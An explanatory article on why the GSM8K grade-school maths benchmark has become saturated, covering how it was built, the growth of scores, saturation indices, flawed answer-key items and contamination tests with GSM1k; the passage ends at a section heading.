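# GSM8K saturation: what high unaided solve rates show about the variety of grade-school maths problems

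## What GSM8K contains and what an unaided solve means

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems in English. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to measure how well language models could carry out calculations with several steps. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. In 2021 these models were bad at such problems because they would start a solution well, make one mistake and never recover. Five years later, even small models solve most of the problems, and the strongest ones score so close to the maximum that their GSM8K results no longer separate them reliably. Researchers call this saturation.

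Models can solve nearly all of GSM8K's problems even if those problems vary widely and call on many skills. Explaining why requires care with words like "score", "skill" and "diversity", which people tend to use loosely when they talk about tests for AI.

### Benchmarks, items and scores

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) define it as a dataset together with a scoring metric, meaning a set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. One question with its reference answer is an item. Benchmarks are enough like school exams that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat models as test takers and use theory from psychology about what can be concluded from a test score.

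Every GSM8K item has a single whole number as its answer. A model earns 1 if its final number matches and 0 if it doesn't, and its accuracy is the total divided by the number of items. The test file has 1,319 items, so each one is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point. Marking ignores the working, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that models sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

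*New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes two things the resulting percentage can describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions from which the test questions are a sample. If a model gets 90% of the 1,319 items right, that figure, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319), or about 0.8 of a percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 88.4% to 91.6%.

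The interval is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three: the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough items. GSM8K has enough items for most purposes, but its independence from the models is more doubtful because the test file has been on the public internet since 2021.

Calling the result a measure of "reasoning" requires a further assumption. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the models' rankings on each. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on benchmarks for other capabilities, such as knowledge, about as well as they agreed with each other. So a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

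The unaided solve rate is the share of items that a model answers correctly from the original question alone, with nobody supplying intermediate answers. The model may write out as many steps of its own as it likes, and doing so helps a great deal. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to state the final answer directly, its solve rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They also gave their models a calculator, and in some experiments had a second model pick the most promising of 100 attempts. Problems solved in these ways still count as unaided here, because the model had to work out for itself which calculations to do.

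### How OpenAI built the dataset

OpenAI hired freelancers through the website Upwork to write the first thousand problems, then used Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for the rest. Surge AI has since published the instructions that OpenAI gave the writers. Under these instructions, a problem should take two to eight steps, use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and involve sums easy enough to do in one's head. The answer should be a single whole number. Writers also shouldn't reuse a setting, so someone who had written a problem about Samantha's trip to the zoo shouldn't write another about the zoo.

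Surge AI favoured writers with degrees in maths or science, and a qualified colleague reviewed each newcomer's first five problems. OpenAI also supplied "seed" questions generated by its large language model GPT-3, which writers could use unchanged, alter or ignore. Most found it easier to ignore them, since many made no sense. In one, John's favourite number was the square root of George's least favourite number, and the task was to find John's favourite number. GSM8K can fairly be called human-written, though an unknown share of its problems began as GPT-3 output.

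Workers then re-solved all the problems, with nobody re-solving their own, and the team repaired or discarded every problem where the answers disagreed. In a further round on a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. They split the collection into a training set and a test set, whose sizes they round to 7.5K and 1K. The dataset card for the public copy, Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K*, has the exact figures of 7,473 and 1,319.

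Cobbe and colleagues wanted GSM8K to have high-quality, highly diverse problems of moderate difficulty, with solutions in ordinary language instead of bare equations. By diversity they meant that problems shouldn't share a linguistic template or differ only in superficial details, a fault they saw in many earlier datasets. A model can do well by imitation if the test problems are near-copies of the training problems, so making each problem "relatively unique" makes the test score more meaningful.

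Surge AI says it enforced this by having its staff turn each problem statement into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then measured the similarity between every two problems and discarded those above a threshold. In one discarded pair, both problems require the same steps but involve different goods. The first gives the price of seven bottles of soda and the price of four bottles of water, and asks what three sodas and two waters would cost. The second gives the price of five pens and the price of four pencils, and asks what three pens and two pencils would cost.

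Here the filter caught two problems with the same structure, but it worked by comparing the text of the questions. Neither Cobbe and colleagues nor Surge AI describes any check on whether two solutions use the same operations in the same order. A problem about soda and a problem about filling a swimming pool could share every step and still be worded very differently. The makers' safeguards therefore mainly address wording and story (they call the set "linguistically diverse"), and the variety in the solution steps depended on what the writers thought of.

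The team also wanted GSM8K to be moderately difficult, meaning hard but not hopeless for the models of 2021. They succeeded, though the problems are no longer hard for current models. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach an 80% solve rate through ordinary training on GSM8K. When OpenAI announced the dataset, it reported that a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60% on a sample of the problems, against 55% for its best system. It attributed the low scores of existing models primarily to the high diversity of the problems. Nobody tested that explanation by making a less diverse GSM8K and trying the same models on it. But if diversity was the main obstacle, models have since overcome it, and the problems are as varied as they were.

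### Janet's ducks

In one problem from the test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three at breakfast, bakes four into muffins for her friends, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 an egg. How many dollars does she make a day?

Janet has 16 − 3 = 13 eggs after breakfast and 13 − 4 = 9 after baking, so she makes 9 × $2 = $18. Each calculation is a step, meaning one operation with a result that the next operation uses. By this count the problem has three steps, but other counts are just as reasonable. The reference solution does both subtractions in a single line. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research study that breaks benchmark problems into parts, adds up the eggs Janet uses (3 + 4 = 7), subtracts them (16 − 7 = 9) and then multiplies. Elsewhere in the study, a language model divides the problem into five steps.

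A skill is a named ability that a person or model assigns to a step or a whole problem. An and colleagues had a language model write skill lists of several lengths for GSM8K and then match each step to one skill. The table shows their five steps for the duck problem, with the labels from the shortest and longest lists.

| Step | Result | Label from a list of 5 skills | Label from a list of 40 skills |
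|---|---|---|---|
| Find how many eggs the ducks lay | 16 | Quantitative language comprehension | Extracting quantitative data from narrative text |
| Take away the breakfast eggs | 13 | Sequential quantity tracking | Sequential quantity tracking |
| Take away the muffin eggs | 9 | Sequential quantity tracking | Sequential quantity tracking |
| Work out how many eggs are left to sell | 9 | Sequential quantity tracking | Determining remaining quantity after consumption and distribution |
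| Multiply by the price | 18 | Unit conversion and rate reasoning | Using unit rates to compute totals |

A skill combination is the set or sequence of labels given to one item, which here is a whole column. The two columns differ even though they label the same problem about Janet and her ducks. The longer list also gives the fourth step its own skill, even though that step produces the same 9 as the third. Skill labels are useful, but nobody can read them off a problem the way one can count its words. Two problems that share a combination under a short list of skills may not share one under a long list.

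If a model gets the duck problem wrong, one could rewrite the question to include the result of the first step: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 7 of them herself, and she sells the others at $2 each. If the model still fails, the next version adds the result of the second step, that she has 9 eggs to sell. An and colleagues call this scaffolding, after the temporary support that a teacher gives a learner. In their illustration, an imaginary model fails with the 7 and succeeds with the 9. Its minimum scaffolding level, k, is 2, because it needed two solved steps. An unaided solve is k = 0, and k = −1 means that the model failed even with every step but the last done for it.

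A value of k = 2 shows that the imaginary model can multiply 9 by 2 but can't reliably get to the 9. An unaided solve shows only that the model reached 18, not whether it calculated 13 or 7 along the way or had seen the problem before.

### Four kinds of variety

People who call a benchmark diverse may mean any of several properties, and a set of problems can have one without the others.

Linguistic diversity is variety in wording and stories. A tiny benchmark might have three problems, in which a baker sells 9 loaves at $2 each, a lorry makes 9 trips carrying 2 tonnes of gravel each time, and 9 singers perform 2 songs each. The stories are unrelated, but the answer to every problem is 9 × 2.

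Skill coverage is the share of a fixed list of skills that the problems require. If the list is addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the problems about loaves, gravel and singers cover one of the four skills, or 25%. Adding a problem about sharing 12 sweets among 3 children raises coverage to 50%. The figure depends on the list, and the same problems would cover much less of a list of forty narrower skills.

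Structural diversity is variety in how problems combine skills, and it is high when few problems share a combination. Six problems that all require adding, then subtracting, then multiplying share one combination. If each problem instead used those three operations in a different order, the set would cover the same skills but contain six combinations, one for each possible order.

Difficulty spread is how much problems vary in difficulty for a particular group of models. If five models attempt five problems, and all five solve the first, four solve the second, and so on down to one that solves the last, the spread is wide. If every model solves every problem, there is no spread, however much the problems differ in their stories, skills and structure.

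Researchers had evidence before GSM8K existed that a more varied set of problems is not always harder. Miao, Liang and Su (2021), in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, introduced ASDiv, a set of 2,305 problems covering most types taught in elementary school, and a measure of vocabulary variety. Cobbe and colleagues credit ASDiv with the same aims of quality and diversity as their own. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) introduced another set, SVAMP. Its vocabulary and problem types are both less varied than those of a comparable portion of ASDiv, but models of the time did worse on it. The paper's suggested explanation is that variety of structure may matter more, because it stops models from relying on shortcuts. That is plausible but unproven, since the two sets had similar numbers of distinct equation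 patterns.

A solve rate depends on both the models tested and the problems they are given. The same 1,319 problems produced low rates in 2021 and produce high ones now. Their wording and solutions have not changed, and neither have the skills they require, provided those skills are classified with the same list of labels. Only the difficulty spread had to change, because it is defined partly by how models perform, and almost no spread is left once every model solves almost every problem. The remaining questions are what else, if anything, solve rates can show about the variety of the problems, and what that variety can show about solve rates.

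A high solve rate makes it hard to learn which combinations of skills defeat a model, because it leaves few failures to examine. If the problems are also structurally diverse, few share a combination, so even those failures are hard to group. An and colleagues tried to compare combinations on GSM8K but could not, because too few problems matched.

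## Published scores and checks of the answer key

When OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, its best system missed 45% of the problems. By late 2026, a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has, missed about 4%. Whether that amounts to saturation depends on how close together the best scores are and how many of the remaining misses come from errors in the answer key rather than the models' own mistakes.

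### How scores rose from 20% to 97%

Cobbe and colleagues started by finetuning GPT-3, that is, training it further on GSM8K's training problems and their written solutions. The version with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6%, and the full version, with 175 billion, scored about 33%.

The second model, which picked among 100 attempts, was a verifier that estimated the probability that a proposed solution was right. To train it, Cobbe and colleagues had the finetuned model write 100 solutions to every training problem and marked each solution by its final answer alone. The verifier improved the solve rate about as much as making the model 30 times bigger, and took the largest model to 55%. The finetuned model learned no new arithmetic from this, but the verifier helped to find the correct solutions it already wrote some of the time. For the smaller model, at least, the solve rate rose with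 the number of attempts up to about 400 per problem and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The next rise in scores came without any training on GSM8K. In 2022 researchers at Google tested PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, by showing it eight worked examples before each new problem. When the examples gave only final answers, PaLM solved 18% of the test set. When they included the steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 57%. The model and the problems were the same both times, so the written steps must account for the difference. Google researchers then had PaLM answer each problem many times and kept its most common answer, which raised the solve rate to 74%.

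OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023. This time the cause is much harder to isolate, because GPT-4 was a new model, trained on more data, and OpenAI had mixed GSM8K's training problems into that data. Training on these problems is legitimate, since they are separate from the test problems. Most later scores are hard to explain for the same reason: developers change a model's size, data and training method all at once and publish one number.

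LLM Reference's *GSM8K*, a web page that collects published scores, is a useful guide to the years since. In November 2026 it covered 86 models, with scores from 13.0% to 96.7%. The table combines some of the page's entries with the earlier results.

| Year | Model | Solve rate | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | 20.6% | Finetuning on GSM8K |
| 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | about 33% | A larger model |
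| 2021 | The same, with a verifier | 55% | Choosing among 100 attempts |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 57% | Chain-of-thought prompting |
| 2022 | The same, with voting | 74% | Taking the most common of many answers |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 92% | A new model, trained partly on GSM8K's training problems |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 94.9% | A new model, trained on code and maths |
| 2026 (date of listing) | Highest score on LLM Reference | 96.7% | Long written reasoning before the answer |

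Small models improved even more. In 2024 the developer Intern-AI reported 85.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model it had trained for maths. A GPT-3 version of about the same size had solved 20.6% three years earlier, so size can't explain the difference. Intern-AI's model is also about 1.4 million times smaller than the one Cobbe and colleagues thought ordinary finetuning would need to reach 80%. Their extrapolation assumed that only size would change, but nearly everything else changed as well.

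Size still helps when other things are roughly equal. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in two sizes. The larger, which uses 21 billion parameters at a time, scored 94.9%, and the smaller, which uses 2.4 billion, scored 86.4%.

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because developers test their models in different ways. Some show the model eight worked examples first, some let it reason at length, and some test a "base" model that hasn't yet had the training that makes it useful as an assistant. DeepSeek reported 89.3% for the base version of its V3 model, below GPT-4's score from almost two years before, though the finished V3 does far better. A difference of two or three points between scores may come from the test conditions alone.

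The latest change is the reasoning model, which its developer trains by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested 24 models on 274 GSM8K problems that they had checked for errors. DeepSeek-V3 missed three, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same laboratory, missed one. On 268 multiple-choice questions in high-school maths, V3 missed 12 and R1 missed two. The new training helped a good deal, but GSM8K was too easy to show much of the improvement.

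### Why laboratories stopped reporting GSM8K

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said that recent models did so well on GSM8K that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. It reported results on a competition exam for high-school students instead. A few months later, Vendrow and colleagues noted that some recent releases from leading laboratories had left out GSM8K. The best models scored about 95% on it at the time.

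Vendrow and colleagues describe the usual life cycle of a benchmark. Researchers create one when models get fewer than half the questions right. Scores climb and level off around 90–95%, people attribute the remaining errors to bad questions, and attention moves to something harder. Vendrow and colleagues object to this last step. A score of 95% does not come close to showing that a model can be trusted with easy problems, even if it may be good enough to retire a benchmark, and once attention has moved on, people have little reason to check.

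The missing scores would have been weaker evidence if OpenAI had not explained why it left them out. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for published results from four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They found none on two older benchmarks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the competition-maths set MATH-500. Saturation is the likely reason, since Indian developers were reporting 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. But Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost, or because another test shows the model in a better light. Their survey did not include GSM8K, but the same caution applies to it, so a missing GSM8K score is a reason to look at the scores that do exist.

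The strongest models are now tested on maths far harder than grade-school problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions from recent mathematics papers. They retired its competition problems because models had become too good at them. The best model's score on the research questions rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in one year, and in August 2026 they had to change how they chose questions because those were also becoming too easy.

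Developers of small models still publish GSM8K scores. IBM reported 85.45% for Granite 4.0 Micro, a model with about 3 billion parameters. PrismML, a company that compresses models, reported 96.06% for a 27-billion-parameter model in which each parameter can take only three values, and 92.80% for a version in which each can take only two. The difference is 43 of the 1,319 test problems, far more than chance would usually produce. GSM8K therefore still measures the accuracy lost to the extra compression, even if it is useless for ranking other groups of models.

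### A definition and an index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to make the idea of saturation precise. They studied 60 text benchmarks, including GSM8K, drawn mostly from the reports that major developers publish with their models.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and the best score is close to the ceiling, the highest score that models can realistically reach. If the top scores are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

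To measure this, they take the top five scores on a benchmark and calculate an index, S, between 0 and 1:

1. Find the gap between the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. The formula is SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m], where m is the "effective" number of test items.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R, and then calculate S = exp(−R²).

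The saturation score S is 1 if the top five models tie, 0.37 if the gap between them is one standard error, and 0.02 if it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call a score of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything less very low. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation.

The index S does not test one of the two conditions, that the leading models have reached the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues have no independent measure of the ceiling, so they use the highest score that any model has reached. The top model is then at the ceiling by definition, and S depends only on how tightly the leaders are bunched relative to chance. LiveBench, which is regularly updated by its makers, has an S of 0.99 even though its leaders score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues say this looks like stagnation. A high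 S for GSM8K would therefore show that the leaders are bunched, but the claim that they have reached the ceiling would need separate support.

The bigger difficulty is the number m, which in an ordinary calculation would be n, the number of items in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default instead, so that the size of a test doesn't dominate the result. GSM8K's 1,319 problems then count as about 36.

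If the best model scores 97% on GSM8K and the fifth best scores 95%, the standard error with m = 36.3 is √[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05)/36.3], or about 4.6 percentage points. The gap is 2 points, so R is 0.44 and S is 0.83, which is high saturation. Changing only m, to 1,319, reduces the standard error to 0.76 points, raises R to 2.62 and lowers S to 0.001, which is very low.

The same thing happens with real scores. The table shows both versions of the formula applied to the five highest GSM8K scores on LLM Reference and to the top scores Akhtar and colleagues list for MATH-500, which has 500 items.

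| Scores | Top | Fifth | S with m = √n | S with m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, illustration | 97.0% | 95.0% | 0.83 (high) | 0.001 (very low) |
| GSM8K, scores on LLM Reference | 96.7% | 94.2% | 0.77 (high) | 0.00007 (very low) |
| MATH-500, scores in the study | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |

Akhtar and colleagues found that their results depend a great deal on this choice. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category when m is the full number of items.

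The full n is right for the narrow question of whether a 2-point gap on 1,319 problems is more than luck in the choice of problems. It probably is, since 2 points is 26 problems. Even the smaller standard error is likely to be too large, because the formula is meant for scores from separate tests, while these models all answer the same problems and several tend to miss the same hard ones. Statistics on individual problems can correct for that.

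Sampling isn't the only source of noise. Akhtar and colleagues took scores from public leaderboards, which often run and mark a test differently, and a larger n doesn't remove those differences. A standard error of 4.6 points makes some allowance for them, but nobody derived the square root from measurements of that noise, so using it is a judgement about how sceptical to be. At the default setting, the top five GSM8K models would need to be roughly 2.7 points apart to fall outside the "high" category, compared with half a point using the full n.

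Calling GSM8K saturated is reasonable if it means that a 2-point lead is too small to be worth acting on, but the best models may still differ in how well they solve the problems. A 2-point lead is about 26 problems, which may be enough to show that one model is better than another but far too few to show which kinds of problem it is better at.

### What saturated benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties associated with a high index, including age. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average S rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend is modest and not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together. They suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test,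 but they can't establish the cause from their data.

The other consistent predictor was the number of test items, with larger tests less saturated. This follows partly from the formula. If the top and fifth models score 97% and 95%, S is 0.89 for a test with 500 items and 0.59 for one with 10,000. Larger tests measure small differences better, so the advice to build them is sound, but the result isn't a discovery about how models behave on large tests.

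Akhtar and colleagues found that hiding the test questions made no measurable difference. This is surprising, because a model may have seen public questions and their answers during training (a problem called contamination). The evidence is weak, though, because the paper gives the number of private benchmarks as eight in one passage and four in another, and either number is too small to rule out a real effect. The study gives no good reason to think that keeping GSM8K's answers secret would have kept the benchmark useful for long, but it doesn't rule that out.

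Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 benchmarks built from templates, in which many questions share a sentence pattern, with 46 whose questions vary naturally, and found no significant difference in saturation. OpenAI attributed much of GSM8K's difficulty to its varied wording. If varied wording protected benchmarks in general, the untemplated ones should have lasted longer, but there is no clear sign that they did. The comparison covers only wording, and the researchers did not record how the questions in each benchmark combine skills.

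Who wrote the questions may matter more. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. But expert questions are often harder, and harder benchmarks take longer to saturate regardless of who writes them.

### How many of the answers are wrong

To decide whether GSM8K scores are near their ceiling, we need to know where that ceiling is. It is below 100%, because a model can't be expected to match a wrong answer in the key or guess which reading of an ambiguous question the writer intended.

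Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of their problems were seriously flawed, which they reported as under 2%. If that rate holds for the test set, about 22 of its problems are flawed, and a model that solved all the others would score 98.3%.

*KisMATH*, a later project, gives a rough comparison. To map how the steps of a solution depend on one another, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 write solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems. They kept only solutions that reached the reference answer, which left 983 problems. That suggests that o3's answers differed from the answer key on at most 17 problems, or 1.7%. The sample probably came from the training problems, since Saha and colleagues describe GSM8K as a set of about 7,500.

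Agreement of this kind can hide bad questions. If a second solver happens to read an ambiguous problem the way its writer did, their answers match and the ambiguity goes undetected.

Vendrow and colleagues set out to build what they call platinum benchmarks, sets of questions clean enough that a perfect score is possible and every miss is a real mistake. They gave 300 randomly chosen GSM8K problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every problem on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected the answer if the question was sound but the answer was wrong, and removed the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or missing information.

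One discarded problem begins with ten stalls that hold 20 cows each. A man then buys 40 cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 8 × 22 = 176 if the new cows are divided among twenty stalls, and 8 × 24 = 192 if they are divided among ten.

In the paper's check of 300 GSM8K problems, 26 were removed and one had its answer corrected, so 27 problems, or 9%, were flawed. The February 2025 text also gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, without explaining the difference. The counts support the higher figure. So does another passage, which says that the share of flawed problems is larger than the roughly 5% that leading models were getting wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because 27 flawed problems in a random sample of 300 give a 95% interval of about 6% to 12% for the whole set.

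The 9% is also a minimum, because the search would miss any bad question on which all the models agreed with the key. It is at least four times Cobbe and colleagues' estimate, but they counted problems on which people came to different answers, while Vendrow and colleagues counted problems that a careful reader would object to, including those that most people would answer in the same way.

### Why a 9% flaw rate does not cap scores at 91%

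The models in the platinum study averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 problems, a score of 96.6%. If 9% of the answers in the key were simply wrong, a model that worked out its own answers could not score much above 91%.

On the cleaned problems, the average fell to 5.2 errors, so the flawed problems account for about 4.9 errors per model. The typical model therefore agreed with the answer key on about 22 of the 27 flawed problems. It missed 18% of the flawed problems and 1.9% of the sound ones.

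Most of this agreement can be explained without memorisation. Only one of the 27 was a good question with a wrong answer. The rest were badly written, and a model can often guess what the writer meant. Some models may also have been trained on the questions and answers, which would help them match the key however bad the question is. The averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

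A better estimate of the ceiling is the score of a model that solved every sound problem and did as well as the average model on the flawed ones. It would miss about 4.9 of the 300 problems and score 98.4%. The top score on LLM Reference's list, 96.7%, is close to that but leaves room for about 20 more correct answers on the full test set. The estimate is rough because models differ in how they handle flawed problems.

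The cleaning also showed that bad problems caused only 48% of the models' errors on GSM8K, and the rest were real mistakes. On SVAMP, a less varied set of word problems from 2021, bad problems caused 77% of the errors, and cleaning cut the average number of errors from 18.8 to 4.3. After cleaning, models missed 1.6% of the SVAMP problems and 1.9% of the GSM8K ones. GSM8K's problems have more varied wording and generally take more steps, but by early 2025 the two sets were almost equally easy for models.

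### The mistakes that remain

None of the 24 models got all 274 cleaned problems right. The table gives error counts for some of the models on these problems and, for comparison, on the 268 high-school questions. These results date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

| Model | Errors on 274 GSM8K problems | Errors on 268 high-school questions |
|---|---|---|
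| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1 | 2 |
| o1 (high effort) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 7 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral Small | 19 | 62 |

Eleven of the 24 models missed three problems or fewer. One more error would change their order, so the cleaned problems are no better at ranking the top models than the original ones were. The formula that Akhtar and colleagues use gives S = 0.98 for these 274 problems with the default m, and 0.72 with the full n. Both count as high saturation, partly because there are so few problems. If the same error rates held for all 1,319 test problems, S with the full n would be 0.20.

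Llama 3.1 405B did as well as o1 on GSM8K but made 28 times as many errors on the high-school questions, so models with equal scores on an easy test can differ greatly in their ability at maths.

At the low end, Mistral Small missed 19 problems, or 7%, which is enough to start looking for patterns but hardly enough to tell which combinations of skills cause trouble. The two best models missed one problem each.

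While reading the models' mistakes on their cleaned maths benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues noticed an odd one by the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated many similar problems to see whether it would recur. In one, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students wants to know how many 6-seat buses it needs. The model correctly worked out that there are 4,422 students and that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then reasoned that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus, rounded up, and answered 738.

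The model could do the multiplication and the division, and it could apply the rule of rounding up the number of buses when a division leaves a remainder. Its mistake was to round up here, where there was no remainder. The error was more common when the correct answer had few divisors, and the model made it 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. A list of the skills that the problem requires would not have suggested this pattern, and Vendrow and colleagues could measure it only by writing new problems.

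## Experiments with new and rewritten problems

A model that memorised GSM8K's public test questions and answers during training could score well on them and still be poor at grade-school problems it hasn't seen. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it contains the questions, but they can change the questions and see whether the solve rate falls.

### GSM1k, a second GSM8K

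In 2024 the data-labelling company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, named the set GSM1k and compared models' scores on it with their scores on GSM8K. If a model does as well on GSM1k, its GSM8K score can't be the result of having seen the answers. A lower score on GSM1k may mean that the model relied on familiarity with GSM8K, but only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so much of the work went into making sure of that.

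Zhang and colleagues asked writers for new problems with the same mix of step counts as GSM8K's, and showed them three GSM8K examples with the required number of steps. GSM8K's reference solutions tag each calculation so that a calculator program can read it, and counting the tags gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. Other workers then solved each draft without seeing the intended answer. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts passed, and an audit removed another 44. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and larger numbers are harder for models, so Zhang and colleagues discarded 170 more to match GSM8K's answer sizes.

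To test whether people could tell the two sets apart, 19 annotators were shown groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. GSM1k may be slightly easier, but with 14 people the difference is well within chance. Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because models of that age solve few such problems.

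The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, according to the final version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS. Their summary on Scale AI's website still has an earlier figure of 13%.

Models in the same family tended to show similar drops. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi series and Mistral's series, whatever its size, did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude series, did about equally well on both sets, and some Claude models did better on the new one.

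Perhaps the leading developers were more careful to keep test questions out of their training data, or perhaps a strong enough model learns to solve this kind of problem whether or not its training data included the test questions. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. The argument is sensible, though it rests on one company's models.

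Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Familiarity with GSM8K added a few points to such models' scores, but most of each score carried over to unpublished problems.

The highest scores on GSM1k were also close to those on GSM8K. On *Math*, Scale AI's accompanying leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.6%, and the next four models scored between 95.1% and 95.7%. People read the final answers, so models didn't lose marks for formatting. Only 50 of the problems were public at the time, so the leading models had very little chance of memorising the set. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, and newer models have since superseded those it ranked.

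GSM1k no longer provides the same assurance against contamination. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish it by June 2025, and the test file is now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so developers could accidentally include it in training data, just as with GSM8K.

### How much of the drop is memorisation

A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for traces of GSM8K in models' training data. For each test problem, they added up the log probabilities a model gave to successive pieces of the text, then divided by the number of characters so that they could compare models that split text differently. The measure is (1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), where c is the number of characters and the model predicts each piece xᵢ from the pieces before it.

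Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The paper reports a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures, of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, as it did with 0.32 in the earlier version, which would make the correlation 0.6. The body of the paper gives 0.36 as the correlation. This is probably right, because Kendall's τ, another rank measure, was 0.29, and τ is usually about two-thirds the size of Spearman's correlation. If so, a model's rank on probability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in its rank on the size of the drop.

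Some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b gave GSM8K the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, but their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in maths, gave GSM8K a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability, and their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped.

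Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that memorisation is only part of the explanation. A developer can also fit a model to GSM8K by training it on similar problems written for that purpose, or by testing several versions and keeping the one with the best GSM8K score. Neither method requires training the model on test questions.

### The same problem with new names and numbers

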